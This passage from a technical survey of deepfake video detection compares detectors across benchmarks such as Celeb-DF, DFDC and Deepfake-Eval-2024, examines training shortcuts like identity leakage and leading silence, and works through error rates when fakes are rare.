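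Log loss makes the fall look worse than it was, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that is 95% confident on each of five clips, and right on four of them, has a log loss of 0.64, close to that of constant guessing. The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734, so the detectors could still rank videos better than chance. With a threshold strict enough to catch only 10% of the fakes, 93% to 98% of the clips flagged by the top five detectors were fake. With a threshold that caught 90% of the fakes, only 54% to 58% of the flagged clips were fake, in a hidden set where half the clips were.

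### Fifteen detectors on Celeb-DF and DFDC

After the competition, researchers usually tested detectors by training them on FaceForensics++ and scoring videos from Celeb-DF v2 and DFDC. The table below lists published video-level AUCs, ordered by Celeb-DF score. Yermakov and colleagues collected many of them. SBI, LAA-Net and LSDA are frame-level CNNs that earlier sections did not cover. LSDA creates varied fakes in the network's feature space. TALL++ is the successor to the thumbnail method TALL.

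| Detector | Year | Input | Network | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | 2020 | Video | CNN | 82.4 | 73.5 (subset) |
| FTCN | 2021 | Video | CNN with one transformer layer | 86.9 | 74.0 (preview release) |
| RealForensics | 2022 | Video | CNN | 86.9 | 75.9 |
| LTTD | 2022 | Video | Transformer | 89.3 | 80.4 |
| AltFreezing | 2023 | Video | CNN | 89.5 | – |
| Natural consistency | 2024 | Video | Transformer | 89.5 | 76.7 |
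| TALL-Swin | 2023 | Video | Transformer | 90.8 | 76.8 |
| LSDA | 2024 | Frame | CNN | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| TALL++ | 2024 | Video | Transformer | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| SBI | 2022 | Frame | CNN | 93.2 | 72.4 |
| CLIP trained on drifting features | 2024 | Video | Transformer | 94.7 | 84.3 |
| DFD-FCG | 2024 | Video | Transformer | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| LAA-Net | 2024 | Frame | CNN | 95.4 | 86.9 (probably preview release) |
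| Effort | 2024 | Frame | Transformer | 95.6 | 84.3 |
| Forensics Adapter | 2024 | Frame | Transformer | 95.7 | 87.2 |

The scores of the architecture families overlap. On Celeb-DF, SBI, a frame-level CNN from 2022, beats TALL++, a video transformer from 2024, but on DFDC TALL++ leads by six points. The video-level CNNs score lowest on Celeb-DF, but they are also among the oldest entries. Four of the top five detectors start from CLIP, and the two that score single frames do slightly better than the two that use video. Pretraining, training data and year of publication all change along with the architecture, so you can't tell from the table which of them matters.

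### SBI and LAA-Net: CNNs trained on blended faces

SBI shows how much the training fakes matter. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) train without any deepfakes. Their program makes two versions of one real frame, changes the colour or sharpness of one of them, and slightly resizes and shifts the face. It then blends the versions:

**I_SB = I_s ⊙ M + I_t ⊙ (1 − M)**

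The source version I_s supplies the face, the target version I_t supplies the surroundings, and M is a face-shaped mask with a softened edge. The result has a blending border and a slight mismatch between face and surroundings, but no other trace of a generator. An ordinary EfficientNet-B4 then learns to separate these images from real ones.

The colour and sharpness changes matter most on Celeb-DF, where the AUC fell from 93.18 to 70.68 without them and to 85.28 without the resizing and shifting. The choice of CNN mattered much less. Shiohara and Yamasaki trained five networks on the same kind of images, and all scored between 90.27 and 93.18. Xception scored lowest, but its 90.27 was still more than 16 points above the 73.7 it reached in the LipForensics comparison after training on the FaceForensics++ fakes. Other settings also differed between those two tests, but the gain is far larger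 than the gaps between the five CNNs.

SBI's weakness is fakes without a border. On faces generated entirely by StyleGAN, its AUC was 69.11.

LAA-Net adds two tasks to training on blended images, which Nguyen (2024) describes in the supplement to *LAA-Net*. One is to predict a heat map of the "vulnerable points", the pixels where blending has the strongest effect. The other is to predict how closely the blending at every other pixel matches the blending at one of these points:

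**C = 1 − |b − B|**

B gives the blending strength at each pixel, and b is its value at the chosen point. If b is 1 and another pixel has the value 0.3, the target for that pixel is 0.3. LAA-Net also combines features from several depths of the CNN so that fine detail reaches the final layers.

In the LAA-Net ablation, the network without LAA-Net's additions scored an AUC of 74.54 on Celeb-DF, and the full detector scored 95.40. But Shiohara and Yamasaki reached 93.18 with the same EfficientNet-B4 and self-blended images, about two points below LAA-Net. Random noise lowered LAA-Net's AUC on FaceForensics++ from 99.96 to 53.9, close to chance.

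### Why the table cannot rank architectures

Part of the problem is that "DFDC" can refer to several different tests. The full dataset has eight manipulation methods. The preview release, which Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, has only two. LipForensics used a selection of videos from the full set. Shiohara and Yamasaki tested SBI on all three and got an AUC of 72.42 on the full set, 76.78 on the LipForensics selection and 86.15 on the preview release. These scores differ by about as much as those in the whole DFDC column.

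SBI therefore scores higher than LipForensics on the same DFDC videos, although SBI's score in the table is lower. FTCN's 74.0 comes from the DFDC preview release. Shiohara and Yamasaki ran FTCN's released code on the full set and measured 71.00.

LAA-Net's 86.9 is probably also a score on the preview release. The LAA-Net results list it under DFDC, but the same column lists SBI at 86.15, which is its preview score. The column also lists AUNet, another detector, at 86.16, while Yermakov and colleagues list AUNet at 73.8 on DFDC. If all three scores come from the preview release, LAA-Net's lead over SBI is 0.8 points instead of 14.5.

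Scores also change as researchers copy them. Yermakov's table gives SBI 82.7 on DFD, a Google collection of deepfakes, but the original SBI paper reports 97.56. The table also gives Effort and the drift-trained CLIP detector identical scores on three datasets, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Yermakov's team lists AUNet as a video-level detector, while Yang, Zhao and Wang (2026) list it as frame-level in *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*.

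Laboratories also handle the test videos differently. When a frame contains several faces, SBI scores all of them and keeps the highest score, while GenD scores only the largest face. SBI gives a score of 0.5 to any video without a detectable face, while GenD excludes such videos. These choices matter most on DFDC, where some clips show more than one person.

How researchers choose the final model also affects the result. Shiohara and Yamasaki chose theirs using only real videos and self-blended images, while Yermakov's team used validation videos from several deepfake collections. The CLIP version of GenD scored 96.0 on Celeb-DF in the team's comparison with published results, but averaged 94.6 over five training runs. It would top the table with the higher figure but rank below the drift-trained detector with the lower one.

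Retests show that the order at the top of the table is uncertain. Yermakov's team ran the released Effort model and measured 93.2 on Celeb-DF and 85.4 on DFDC, compared with 95.6 and 84.3 in the original paper. The same team's scores for Forensics Adapter matched the published ones, but Yang and colleagues measured 92.9 for it on Celeb-DF and 88.3 on DFDC, compared with the published 95.7 and 87.2. The five highest Celeb-DF scores in the table are within one point of each other, so a retest could put them in almost any order.

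### DeepfakeBench and DF40

DeepfakeBench (2023) reduces these differences by running published methods in one code base on the same face crops. Under its settings, many specialised designs lose most of their advantage. Yang and colleagues list frame-level AUCs for older detectors trained on FaceForensics++. At least some of these appear to come from DeepfakeBench, since both report the same Face X-ray score on DFDC.

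| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | Mean of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 73.7 | 70.8 | 75.5 |
| Face X-ray | 67.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| F3-Net | 73.5 | 70.2 | 74.9 |
| Attention layer by Dang's team | 74.4 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| SPSL, a frequency-based CNN | 76.5 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| LSDA | 83.0 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| Forensics Adapter (retested by Yang's team) | 88.2 | 86.1 | 89.6 |

The attention layer by Dang's team has the same mean score as plain Xception. Two methods work with frequencies: F3-Net scores slightly lower than Xception, and SPSL scores about one point higher. Only LSDA, which changes the training data in feature space, and Forensics Adapter, which starts from CLIP, make larger gains.

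Even when detectors are tested under shared settings, comparisons with published scores can mix different versions of a dataset. In the survey by Nguyen-Le and colleagues, Face X-ray's DFDC score fell by almost 18 points in DeepfakeBench. But Shiohara and Yamasaki list the published score, 80.92, under DFDC's preview release. Yang's table gives Face X-ray 69.4 on that release, so the fall on matching data is 11.5 points. Part of that may come from scoring frames instead of videos. In Yang's tests, averaging frame scores over each video raised the AUC of Forensics Adapter on Celeb-DF from 88.2 to 92.9.

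DF40 (2024) addresses a different weakness, the small number of generators in older test sets. It covers 40 ways of making fakes, including programs that synthesise the entire face. Yang and colleagues tested three detectors trained on FaceForensics++ on four of these programs: their own; Forensics Adapter; and VLAForge, another 2026 detector. These are the video-level AUCs:

| Detector | VQGAN | StyleGAN-XL | SiT | DiT |
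|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 99.8 | 96.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| VLAForge | 99.5 | 99.3 | 88.0 | 81.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.5 | 88.1 | 82.4 |

Scores depended much more on the generator than on the detector. All three detectors were nearly perfect on VQGAN and scored 17 to 20 points lower on DiT, a diffusion model, while the largest gap between detectors on any one generator was about three points. Forensics Adapter did well on VQGAN even though its training focuses on blending borders, which fully synthetic faces do not have. Its frozen CLIP encoder probably picks up other cues.

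### Fourteen datasets

Yermakov and colleagues ran the released Forensics Adapter and Effort models alongside GenD on 14 datasets, using for each model the face preparation its developers had used. GenD's figures are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | Celeb-DF++ | DeepSpeak v1.1 | DeepSpeak v2 | Mean of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 95.7 | 87.3 | 75.6 | 81.8 | 72.8 | 88.4 |
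| Effort | 93.2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 82.1 | 64.4 | 88.5 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 94.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 77.7 | 91.2 |

Forensics Adapter scores highest on Celeb-DF v2 and DFDC, the two datasets that most papers report, but has the lowest mean score across all 14.

The two Celeb-DF columns show the effect of newer generators fairly well. Both test sets have 178 real videos, presumably the same ones, but the fakes in v2 come from one method and those in Celeb-DF++ come from 22. The fakes therefore probably cause most of the drop in scores from v2 to Celeb-DF++, which is 20 points for Forensics Adapter, 14.5 for Effort and 8.7 for GenD.

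DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 collection with six generators, is the hardest of the 14 datasets for all three detectors, and Effort scores 64.4 on it. A mean near 90 hides this because it weights every dataset equally, including UADFV, which has only 98 videos and on which all three detectors score above 97.

The size of GenD's lead also depends on which datasets are averaged. Its validation videos came from FFIW, Celeb-DF++ and both DeepSpeak releases. Over the other ten datasets, the means are 93.1 for GenD, 92.2 for Effort and 91.7 for Forensics Adapter, which cuts GenD's margin over Effort from 2.7 points to 0.9.

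Newer datasets are not always harder. GenD scores 97.8 on IDForge from 2024 and 86.4 on DFDC from 2019. Yermakov's team also trained models on single datasets from different years. The model trained on DeepSpeak v2 did well on that dataset's test videos but poorly on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF v2. The model trained on FaceForensics++, which is older and more varied, performed better across datasets from different years.

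### Results since late 2025

*FakeRadar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a video-level detector based on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. During training, it generates artificial features near the edges of the clusters formed by real and fake videos, and learns to treat them as a third class representing unknown forgeries. It scored 91.7 on Celeb-DF and 84.1 on DFDC, compared with 88.2 and 78.3 without these additions. The team describes FakeRadar as the best on every unseen dataset in its comparison, but the comparison omits Effort, Forensics Adapter and SBI. SBI had scored 93.2 on Celeb-DF three years earlier.

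Li and colleagues also trained detectors on a single FaceForensics++ method and tested them on the other three. Trained only on FaceSwap, FakeRadar scored 96.4 on DeepFakes but 52.6 on NeuralTextures, so CLIP pretraining did not help it detect small mouth changes when it had seen only face swaps. In the same experiment, AltFreezing, trained on Face2Face, scored 63.0 on FaceSwap and 70.3 on NeuralTextures. An ordinary 3D ResNet-50 scored 89.5 and 91.6 on the same pairings in the FTCN experiments, although AltFreezing is an improved way of training that kind of network. Zheng's team chose the checkpoints for the FTCN experiments using videos from all four methods, which probably explains part of the gap.

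Newer work continues SBI's approach. *DeepShield* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) blends whole clips instead of single frames, deforms the mask the same way throughout each clip, and uses the known mask to label each patch as real or fake. *LAA-X* (Nguyen, 2026) extends LAA-Net and adds a second model, LAA-Former.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported the highest DFDC score among these detectors, 89.5, along with 95.1 on Celeb-DF. Their frame-level detector guides a frozen CLIP encoder, much as Forensics Adapter does. It trains on pairs of frames with the same content, mostly made by different forgery methods, swapping their forgery features and learning to rebuild their fine detail. Its DFDC score is 2.3 points above the published result for Forensics Adapter, but 1.2 above the team's own retest of it and 0.2 above VLAForge. On Celeb-DF, it scores 2.2 points above the retested Forensics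 Adapter and 0.6 below the published result. The team used one fixed random seed, so the lead over VLAForge could be due to chance.

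## What detectors learn from flawed training data

Training rewards any feature that separates real videos from fakes, even one unrelated to forgery. If every fake in a collection came from a dark studio and every real video from a bright one, a network could reach a loss near zero by measuring brightness. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *ED⁴* (2024) describes a detector that relies on a shortcut as learning only the correlation between some characteristic and the label, and gives the person's identity and the content of the image as examples. An in-dataset test cannot expose a shortcut, because the test videos share the training videos' flaw. To find one, researchers have to remove the suspected feature, or make it equally common in real and fake videos, and see how far the score falls.

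### Identity leakage

A face-swap program does not copy the donor's face exactly, so the face it produces matches neither of the two people involved. The fake faces in a training set therefore look like a different group of people from the real ones, and a network can learn to tell the two groups apart. In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the main reason detectors fail on unfamiliar datasets.

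Researchers trained five CNNs on FaceForensics++ with only real-or-fake labels, froze them, and then trained a linear layer on their features to identify the person in each image. The layer did so with varying success on FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and LFW, a face-recognition dataset, although the CNNs had never trained on the last two. The features therefore contain information about identity, but the detectors may not use it.

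To measure the effect on the verdict, Dong's team reasoned that no single part of a face identifies a person, while the parts together do. They divided each image into small cells and calculated how much of the detector's output came from the cells acting jointly:

**I = [f(face) − f(blank)] − Σ [f(cell i alone) − f(blank)]**

Here f is the detector's raw output. For example, if a blank image scores 0, the whole face scores 3 and the separate cells add up to 1, then the joint part I is 2. The researchers used I alone as the score for each frame. On FaceForensics++, this score's AUC ranged from 81.53 for ResNet-18 to 99.58 for ResNet-50. On Celeb-DF, it was between 44.43 and 49.47 for all five networks, slightly worse than guessing.

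The joint part is an imperfect proxy for identity because it would also include other evidence, such as a blending border that crosses several cells or a mouth that does not match the chin. The experiment shows that what the networks learned from combinations of regions did not transfer, and identity is one plausible explanation.

The team's remedy directs the network to small areas, which reveal little about who a person is. An added module, similar to an object detector, predicts boxes around the altered areas. To obtain training images with known boxes, a program finds the window where a fake differs most from its source frame and pastes only that window into the source. It also makes some fakes by blending in the whole face again. These are the AUCs for ResNet-34 after training on FaceForensics++:

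| Training | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|
| Real-or-fake labels only | 64.05 | 48.73 |
| With ordinary image augmentation | 80.07 | 62.46 |
| With augmentation and re-blended fakes | 86.68 | 67.94 |
| With augmentation, re-blended fakes and the box module | 91.15 | 71.49 |

Cropping, blurring and compressing the training images added 16 of the 27 points gained on Celeb-DF. Blur removes the fine traces of particular generators much more effectively than it hides identity, since a slightly blurred face is still recognisable, though Dong and colleagues suggest that such augmentation also disrupts identity. The re-blended fakes and the box module added the other 11 points on Celeb-DF, and 9 on DFDC.

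Another of their experiments suggests that the box module does more than suppress identity, because learning where the forgery lies also seems to help. They added the module to SBI, whose training fakes are blends of a face with itself, so identity cannot separate real from fake. The AUC still rose from 72.42 to 79.57 on DFDC and from 93.18 to 94.15 on Celeb-DF.

Later papers differ on whether detectors should ignore identity. *FRIDAY* (2024) trains the detector to produce features orthogonal to those of a face recogniser. *SELFI* (2025) treats identity as a useful signal and tests a small classifier trained only on the output of a frozen face recogniser. The joint scores suggest that identity helps on familiar data and misleads elsewhere, which would make the two views compatible.

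### Silence at the start of fake clips

Many fakes in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M begin with a very brief silence that the real clips lack. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) report that a classifier given only this silence reached AUCs of 98.4 and 98.2 on the two datasets. When they trimmed the silence, its performance fell to near chance. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Xception, which uses only the images, had an AUC below 70 on AV-Deepfake1M, about 30 points lower than the silence-only classifier.

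Klemt and colleagues found the silence in every FakeAVCeleb category with a cloned voice. The 9,000 fakes that keep the original soundtrack presumably lack it, so an AUC of 98 is possible only if nearly all the fakes tested have cloned voices. Smeu's team found LAV-DF, AVLips and DFDC largely free of the problem.

Smeu and colleagues also ran published detectors on the clips before and after trimming the silence. These included Chugh's dissonance detector, the sound-only network RawNet2 and the delay detector by Feng's team. Detectors trained on labelled fakes had learned to rely on the silence and did worse without it. The delay detector trains only on real videos, so it could not learn to associate silence with fakes.

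The researchers' own detector, AVH-Align, applies the same principle. It learns from real videos how speech features of the lips and the sound align, and treats poor alignment as a sign of forgery. In their comparison, an otherwise matching detector trained on labelled fakes did learn the shortcut. Training on real videos also guards against undiscovered flaws, but it does not correct the test set. A silent opening can still help the detector if it happens to lower the alignment score.

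*Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) creates fakes from 50,000 real VoxCeleb2 clips by blending and splicing pieces of the same clip. Real and fake examples therefore share a speaker, a setting and a recording, so they have few accidental differences beyond those the blending introduces.

A much simpler remedy works for detectors that do train on fakes. Klemt's team trained a simple late-fusion network in two ways, on clips from the start of each video and on clips from random positions. They tested both versions on real video with a cloned voice, a category left out of training. The table gives AUCs before and after trimming.

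| Version of the network | Fixed start: original | Fixed start: trimmed | Random start: original | Random start: trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames, one class per manipulation | 99.98 | 53.69 | 93.87 | 92.62 |
| Spaced frames, real or fake only | 92.65 | 47.59 | 81.00 | 79.24 |
| Spaced frames, one class per manipulation | 99.98 | 96.38 | 99.32 | 98.46 |

Once the silence was removed, two of the three versions performed at about chance, despite scoring 92.65 and 99.98 on the original clips. Random starts eliminated nearly all of this dependence on silence. The last row suggests that a detector can recognise these voices without the shortcut, but FakeAVCeleb has only one voice cloner, so other training categories contained voices from the same program. DeepSpeak v1 has a weaker version of the flaw. Trimming lowered one network's AUC there by 5 points on Wav2Lip fakes and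 8 on fakes from another lip-sync program, and random starts again reduced the drop.

### Audio-visual results in doubt

The silence casts doubt on detectors that use sound and were trained on labelled fakes from FakeAVCeleb or AV-Deepfake1M, then tested on the same dataset. The clearest case is AV-Lip-Sync+, by Shahzad and colleagues, whose lead over the picture-only LipForensics came mostly from fakes with cloned voices. AVTENet (2023) was also trained on FakeAVCeleb soundtracks, and 12 of the 20 fakes in its comparison with human viewers had a cloned voice.

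The same objection applies to AVFF's result on cloned voices and AVoiD-DF's overall score. Nobody has published scores for either detector on trimmed clips, and Klemt and colleagues list both models as not publicly available. These detectors may well recognise synthetic speech, as the network with random starts did, but their published scores don't distinguish that ability from use of the shortcut.

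Sound did not improve detection on the standard FakeAVCeleb split, even with the shortcut available. The picture-only detectors LipForensics and RealForensics scored 99.81 and 99.96, while AVFF, which also uses sound, scored 99.10. This adds to the evidence that fusing sound and picture helps only slightly with altered faces.

The silence is less likely to have affected several other results. It cannot explain AVFF's high score on KoDF, where all the soundtracks are real. Zhou and Lim's original experiments used FaceForensics++ and DFDC, and BA-TFD and UMMAFormer made gains on LAV-DF, which does not have the flaw.

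### Pairing each fake with its source

The FaceForensics++ training set contains the original of every fake, which limits shortcuts. Yermakov and colleagues tested how much this matters. They drew 20 paired training sets from FaceForensics++, in which every fake came from one of the real videos in the set, and 20 unpaired ones, in which none did. All the sets had the same real videos and the same number of fakes.

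Networks trained on unpaired sets fitted the training data faster but did worse on validation videos. For the Perception Encoder version of GenD, the lightly tuned image encoder, the average AUC over 14 other datasets was 90.0 with pairing and 85.3 without. Pairing helped on every dataset, by 10.5 points on Celeb-DF and 9.3 on DeepSpeak v1.1, but by only 0.7 on DFDC. CLIP showed the same pattern in training, as did further sets drawn from Celeb-DF and FakeAVCeleb.

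Pairing works because it stops the setting from indicating whether a video is fake. If a kitchen appears in one real video and one fake, the best prediction from the kitchen alone is a 0.5 probability of fake, which gives a loss of 0.69. If it appears only in a fake, the network can memorise it and bring the loss close to zero. The unpaired sets presumably contained more varied scenes, since their fakes came from footage that was not among the real videos, but this variety did not make up for the missing originals. Pairing does not fully solve identity leakage, because a face swap keeps the original's background but shows a different face.

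Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairTalking-Bench*, found a more extreme failure in talking-head videos, which are generated from a single picture of a face and a speech recording. The real videos in their training set come from existing video collections, and the faces in the fakes come from FFHQ, a collection of photographs, so no person appears in both the real and the fake videos. They trained four detectors on this set and tested them on new videos, first with different people in the real and fake clips and then with the same people in both. They repeated the second test with 126 volunteers they filmed.

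| Detector | Different people | Same people | Same people, newly filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.98 | 46.24 | 45.36 |
| FTCN | 99.54 | 42.20 | 37.78 |
| TALL | 99.92 | 46.44 | 45.92 |
| Forensics Adapter | 99.99 | 54.54 | 50.19 |

The fakes in all three tests came from the same eight generators as the training fakes, so the detectors could have learned the generators' traces, but their near-perfect scores in the first column came from something else. Wu and colleagues propose that the detectors relied on people's identities. In a further test, they kept the real videos and the soundtracks fixed and changed only the pictures used to generate the fakes. The AUCs were at least 97.97 when the pictures showed different people from the real videos and between 42 and 55 when they showed the same people.

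But a portrait photograph differs from a video frame in sharpness, lighting and pose as well as in who it shows, and any of these differences could carry over into the fake. The experiment proves that the detectors used a shortcut, but not that the shortcut was identity. It also does not cover face swaps, and the researchers did not retrain the detectors on paired talking heads to see whether that would fix the problem.

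### Older and newer training data

Training on newer fakes does not necessarily make a detector generalize better. When Yermakov's team trained the same model on one dataset at a time, the version trained on FaceForensics++ (2019) generalized more widely than the one trained on DeepSpeak v2 (2025). It matched or beat the DeepSpeak version even on many recent datasets, and the DeepSpeak version did poorly on DFDM, a 2022 face-swap dataset.

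The team attributes this to the variety of methods in FaceForensics++, but FaceForensics++ has only four generators, while DeepSpeak v2 has six. The collections also differ in their speakers, scenes and compression, and each year has only one collection, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of age. It does show that new fakes do not contain all the traces of old ones, so a detector trained only on recent material can miss a simple face swap from 2020.

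Newer fakes can be harder to detect. GenD, trained on FaceForensics++, did worse on Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2 than on the older Celeb-DF v2. Talking-head videos are also hard to detect. Wu and colleagues took 12 released detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and tested them, without retraining, on their collection of talking-head videos. SBI did best, with an AUC of 81.04, followed by AltFreezing with 76.76. Effort scored 71.24 and Forensics Adapter 59.74, although both score above 93 on Celeb-DF.

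Yermakov and colleagues recommend training detectors on fakes from old and new methods together. They trained on one dataset at a time, so their experiment does not measure how much a mixture would help.

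## Performance on fakes collected from the internet

Fakes that circulate online come from many programs, and people often trim, caption, filter and repost them. In the 2020 competition, the best AUC on internet clips was 0.734. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, using 45 hours of video that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made. Detectors with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on research datasets scored 0.50 to 0.63 on these videos.

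### Collecting and labelling Deepfake-Eval-2024

People submitted most kinds of media through TrueMedia.org, the non-profit that used GenConViT. The site opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the general public in September. Chandra's team added posts from X that Community Notes, the platform's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, had marked as possibly manipulated. Earlier collections came from searches for words such as "deepfake", which mostly find fakes whose makers say they are fake. After removing duplicates and videos without a realistic face, the team had 1,072 real and 964 fake videos in 49 languages, averaging 80 seconds.

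Three experienced labellers and four research interns labelled the videos. They counted a video as fake if AI had generated or altered any part of it. They first looked for the original footage or a report by a fact-checking organisation. If they found neither, they judged the video by its appearance, mainly the lips. They took crisp lips that matched the sound perfectly as a sign of a real video, and lips that were roughly in time but unnatural as a sign of a fake. They labelled face swaps from 2023 or later as fake, because most recent ones use AI. They labelled older face swaps "unknown", and the team dropped every video with that label.

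These rules probably make the collection easier than the material people submitted. A very good lip-sync fake with no traceable source could be labeled "real", and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. Dropping the unknown videos also removes cases that neither research nor close inspection could settle.

To check the labels, the team's leader reviewed 243 videos that other people had labelled and disagreed on 6.6% of them. The disagreement was between real and fake for only 2.1% of the videos, and the other disagreements involved the "unknown" label. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. But two people who follow the same rules can be fooled by the same video, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct.

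### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The researchers tested three detectors that use only the picture and two that also use sound. Styleflow, the only one new here, examines style vectors, which compactly describe a face's appearance. AVF is the delay detector by Feng's team, and FGI looks for small inconsistencies between sound and picture. The table gives AUCs.

| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
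|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AVF | 0.945 (FakeAVCeleb), 0.87 (KoDF) | 0.58 | – |
| FGI | 0.845 (FakeAVCeleb), 0.98 (DFDC) | 0.42 | – |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, but in their table the three picture-only detectors lost 34%, 43% and 46% of their original AUC, an average of 41%. The same calculation matches the averages they report for the other detectors, 48% for audio and 45% for image. They also give 0.58 as the highest AUC of any picture-only or sound-only detector, although GenConViT's is 0.63, so their text may describe an earlier set of video results.

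Even the corrected percentage understates the loss, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance performance. GenConViT lost about 70% of its margin over chance, and FTCN lost all of it. FTCN's published recall (the share of fakes it catches) is 0.67 and its published miss rate is 0.66, but the two must add up to 1. Its other scores fit a recall of 0.34, which would mean it flagged 34% of the fakes and 33% of the real videos.

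The original scores also come from different kinds of test. GenConViT was tested on the same collections it was trained on, while FTCN's 0.87 comes from Celeb-DF, which it was never trained on. The researchers left out of each detector's score any video it failed to process, so the detectors' results may cover slightly different videos.

The labelling rules may partly explain the low scores of the two audio-visual detectors. Labellers marked a video as real if they could confirm that it was unaltered footage with new speech dubbed over it, so a detector that flags mismatched lips and speech is scored as wrong on these videos.

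The fine-tuned scores come from training each picture-only detector further on 60% of the collection and testing it on the other 40%. GenConViT's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and its accuracy reached 75%. But the test videos come from the same year and sources as the training videos, so this is an in-dataset test. It shows that the network can learn to detect 2024 fakes from about 1,200 examples, but not how well it would detect fakes from 2025.

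Better tuning might raise these scores. On the collection's still images, Chandra's team had measured 63% accuracy for a simple classifier on CLIP features, while always answering "fake" gives 61%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81% on these images by fine-tuning all the weights of similar pretrained networks with carefully chosen learning rates, but they did not test video.

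### Commercial detectors

Chandra and colleagues also tested six video detectors from companies that worked with TrueMedia.org, in the versions available in December 2024. Their contracts did not allow them to say which company made which detector. The best had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.79, slightly below that of fine-tuned GenConViT, but it had not been trained on this collection. The next two had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64.

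A newer commercial product does little better. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, on the 814 videos that Chandra's team had set aside for testing. Its AUC was 0.822 (95% confidence interval 0.791 to 0.848). At its standard threshold, it caught 58% of the fakes and flagged 14% of the real videos. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes.

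### Which videos cause errors

Chandra's team examined the test videos by hand to find what the misclassified ones had in common. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces than on other videos. Scoring each person separately, as Coccomini's team did, might narrow this gap.

Accuracy was 17.4% lower on videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object, body or location. A detector that examines only the face may correctly classify the face as real but misclassify the video. GenConViT and FTCN were also 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion generators such as OpenAI's Sora. The researchers identified these videos by watermarks and typical visual flaws, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

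Fine-tuning helped with some of these videos much more than others. The gap for diffusion videos shrank to 5.4%, which suggests that the detectors had mainly lacked examples of them. The gap for mixed faces shrank to 16.9%, but the gap for changes outside the face grew to 35.5%, probably because the detectors improved on face fakes but not on these. More training data alone may not fix this if the detector still crops every frame to the face. Many other errors had no visible cause.

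### What the error rates mean when fakes are rare

After fine-tuning, GenConViT missed 35% of the fakes and flagged 17% of the real videos as fake. At those rates, a news organisation checking 1,000 videos, 10 of them fake, would catch 6 or 7 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 168 real videos.

Only about 4% of the roughly 175 flagged videos would be fake, so staff would examine about 26 real videos for every fake they found. A video that passed the check would still have a 0.4% chance of being fake, down from 1% before the check.

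On Chandra's test videos, where nearly half are fake, the same detector is correct for 78% of the videos it flags. It is therefore much more useful for checking videos that someone already suspects than for screening every upload.

With a stricter threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. At the strict setting, BitMind's detector would raise about 10 false alarms on the same 1,000 videos and find 2 or 3 of the 10 fakes, so roughly one alarm in five would be correct.

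### Fully generated video

Many newer fakes contain no original footage. *Detecting AI-Generated Video* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that fully synthetic videos have fewer traces of editing, so detection relies more on consistency over a long stretch of video, factual plausibility and records of the video's origin.

Li, Ran and Chen (2026), in *FakeI2V-Bench*, tested how detectors cope with this change. They took four face detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and ran them on two collections of manipulated faces, Celeb-DF v2 and DFD, and two of generated video, GenVidBench and GenVideo. They also tested detectors designed for generated video, including DeMamba and D3. These are the AUCs:

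| Detector | Celeb-DF v2 | DFD | GenVidBench | GenVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN | 88.9 | 95.3 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| UIA-ViT | 87.2 | 84.5 | 76.5 | 64.3 |
| AltFreezing | 92.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 53.1 |
| LAA-Net | 85.4 | 78.9 | 43.6 | 59.4 |
| DeMamba | 54.4 | 51.8 | 88.7 | 93.7 |
| D3 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 83.5 | 94.4 |

The face detectors did much worse on generated video, and the detectors for generated video were near chance on faces. Someone who does not know how a suspicious video was made therefore cannot rely on either kind alone.

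The collections in the two right-hand columns contain scenes such as food and landscapes, so scores on them are weak evidence of how a face detector would handle a generated video of a person talking. Their real and generated videos also come from different sources and have different frame rates, so some scores above chance may reflect those differences instead of signs of generation.

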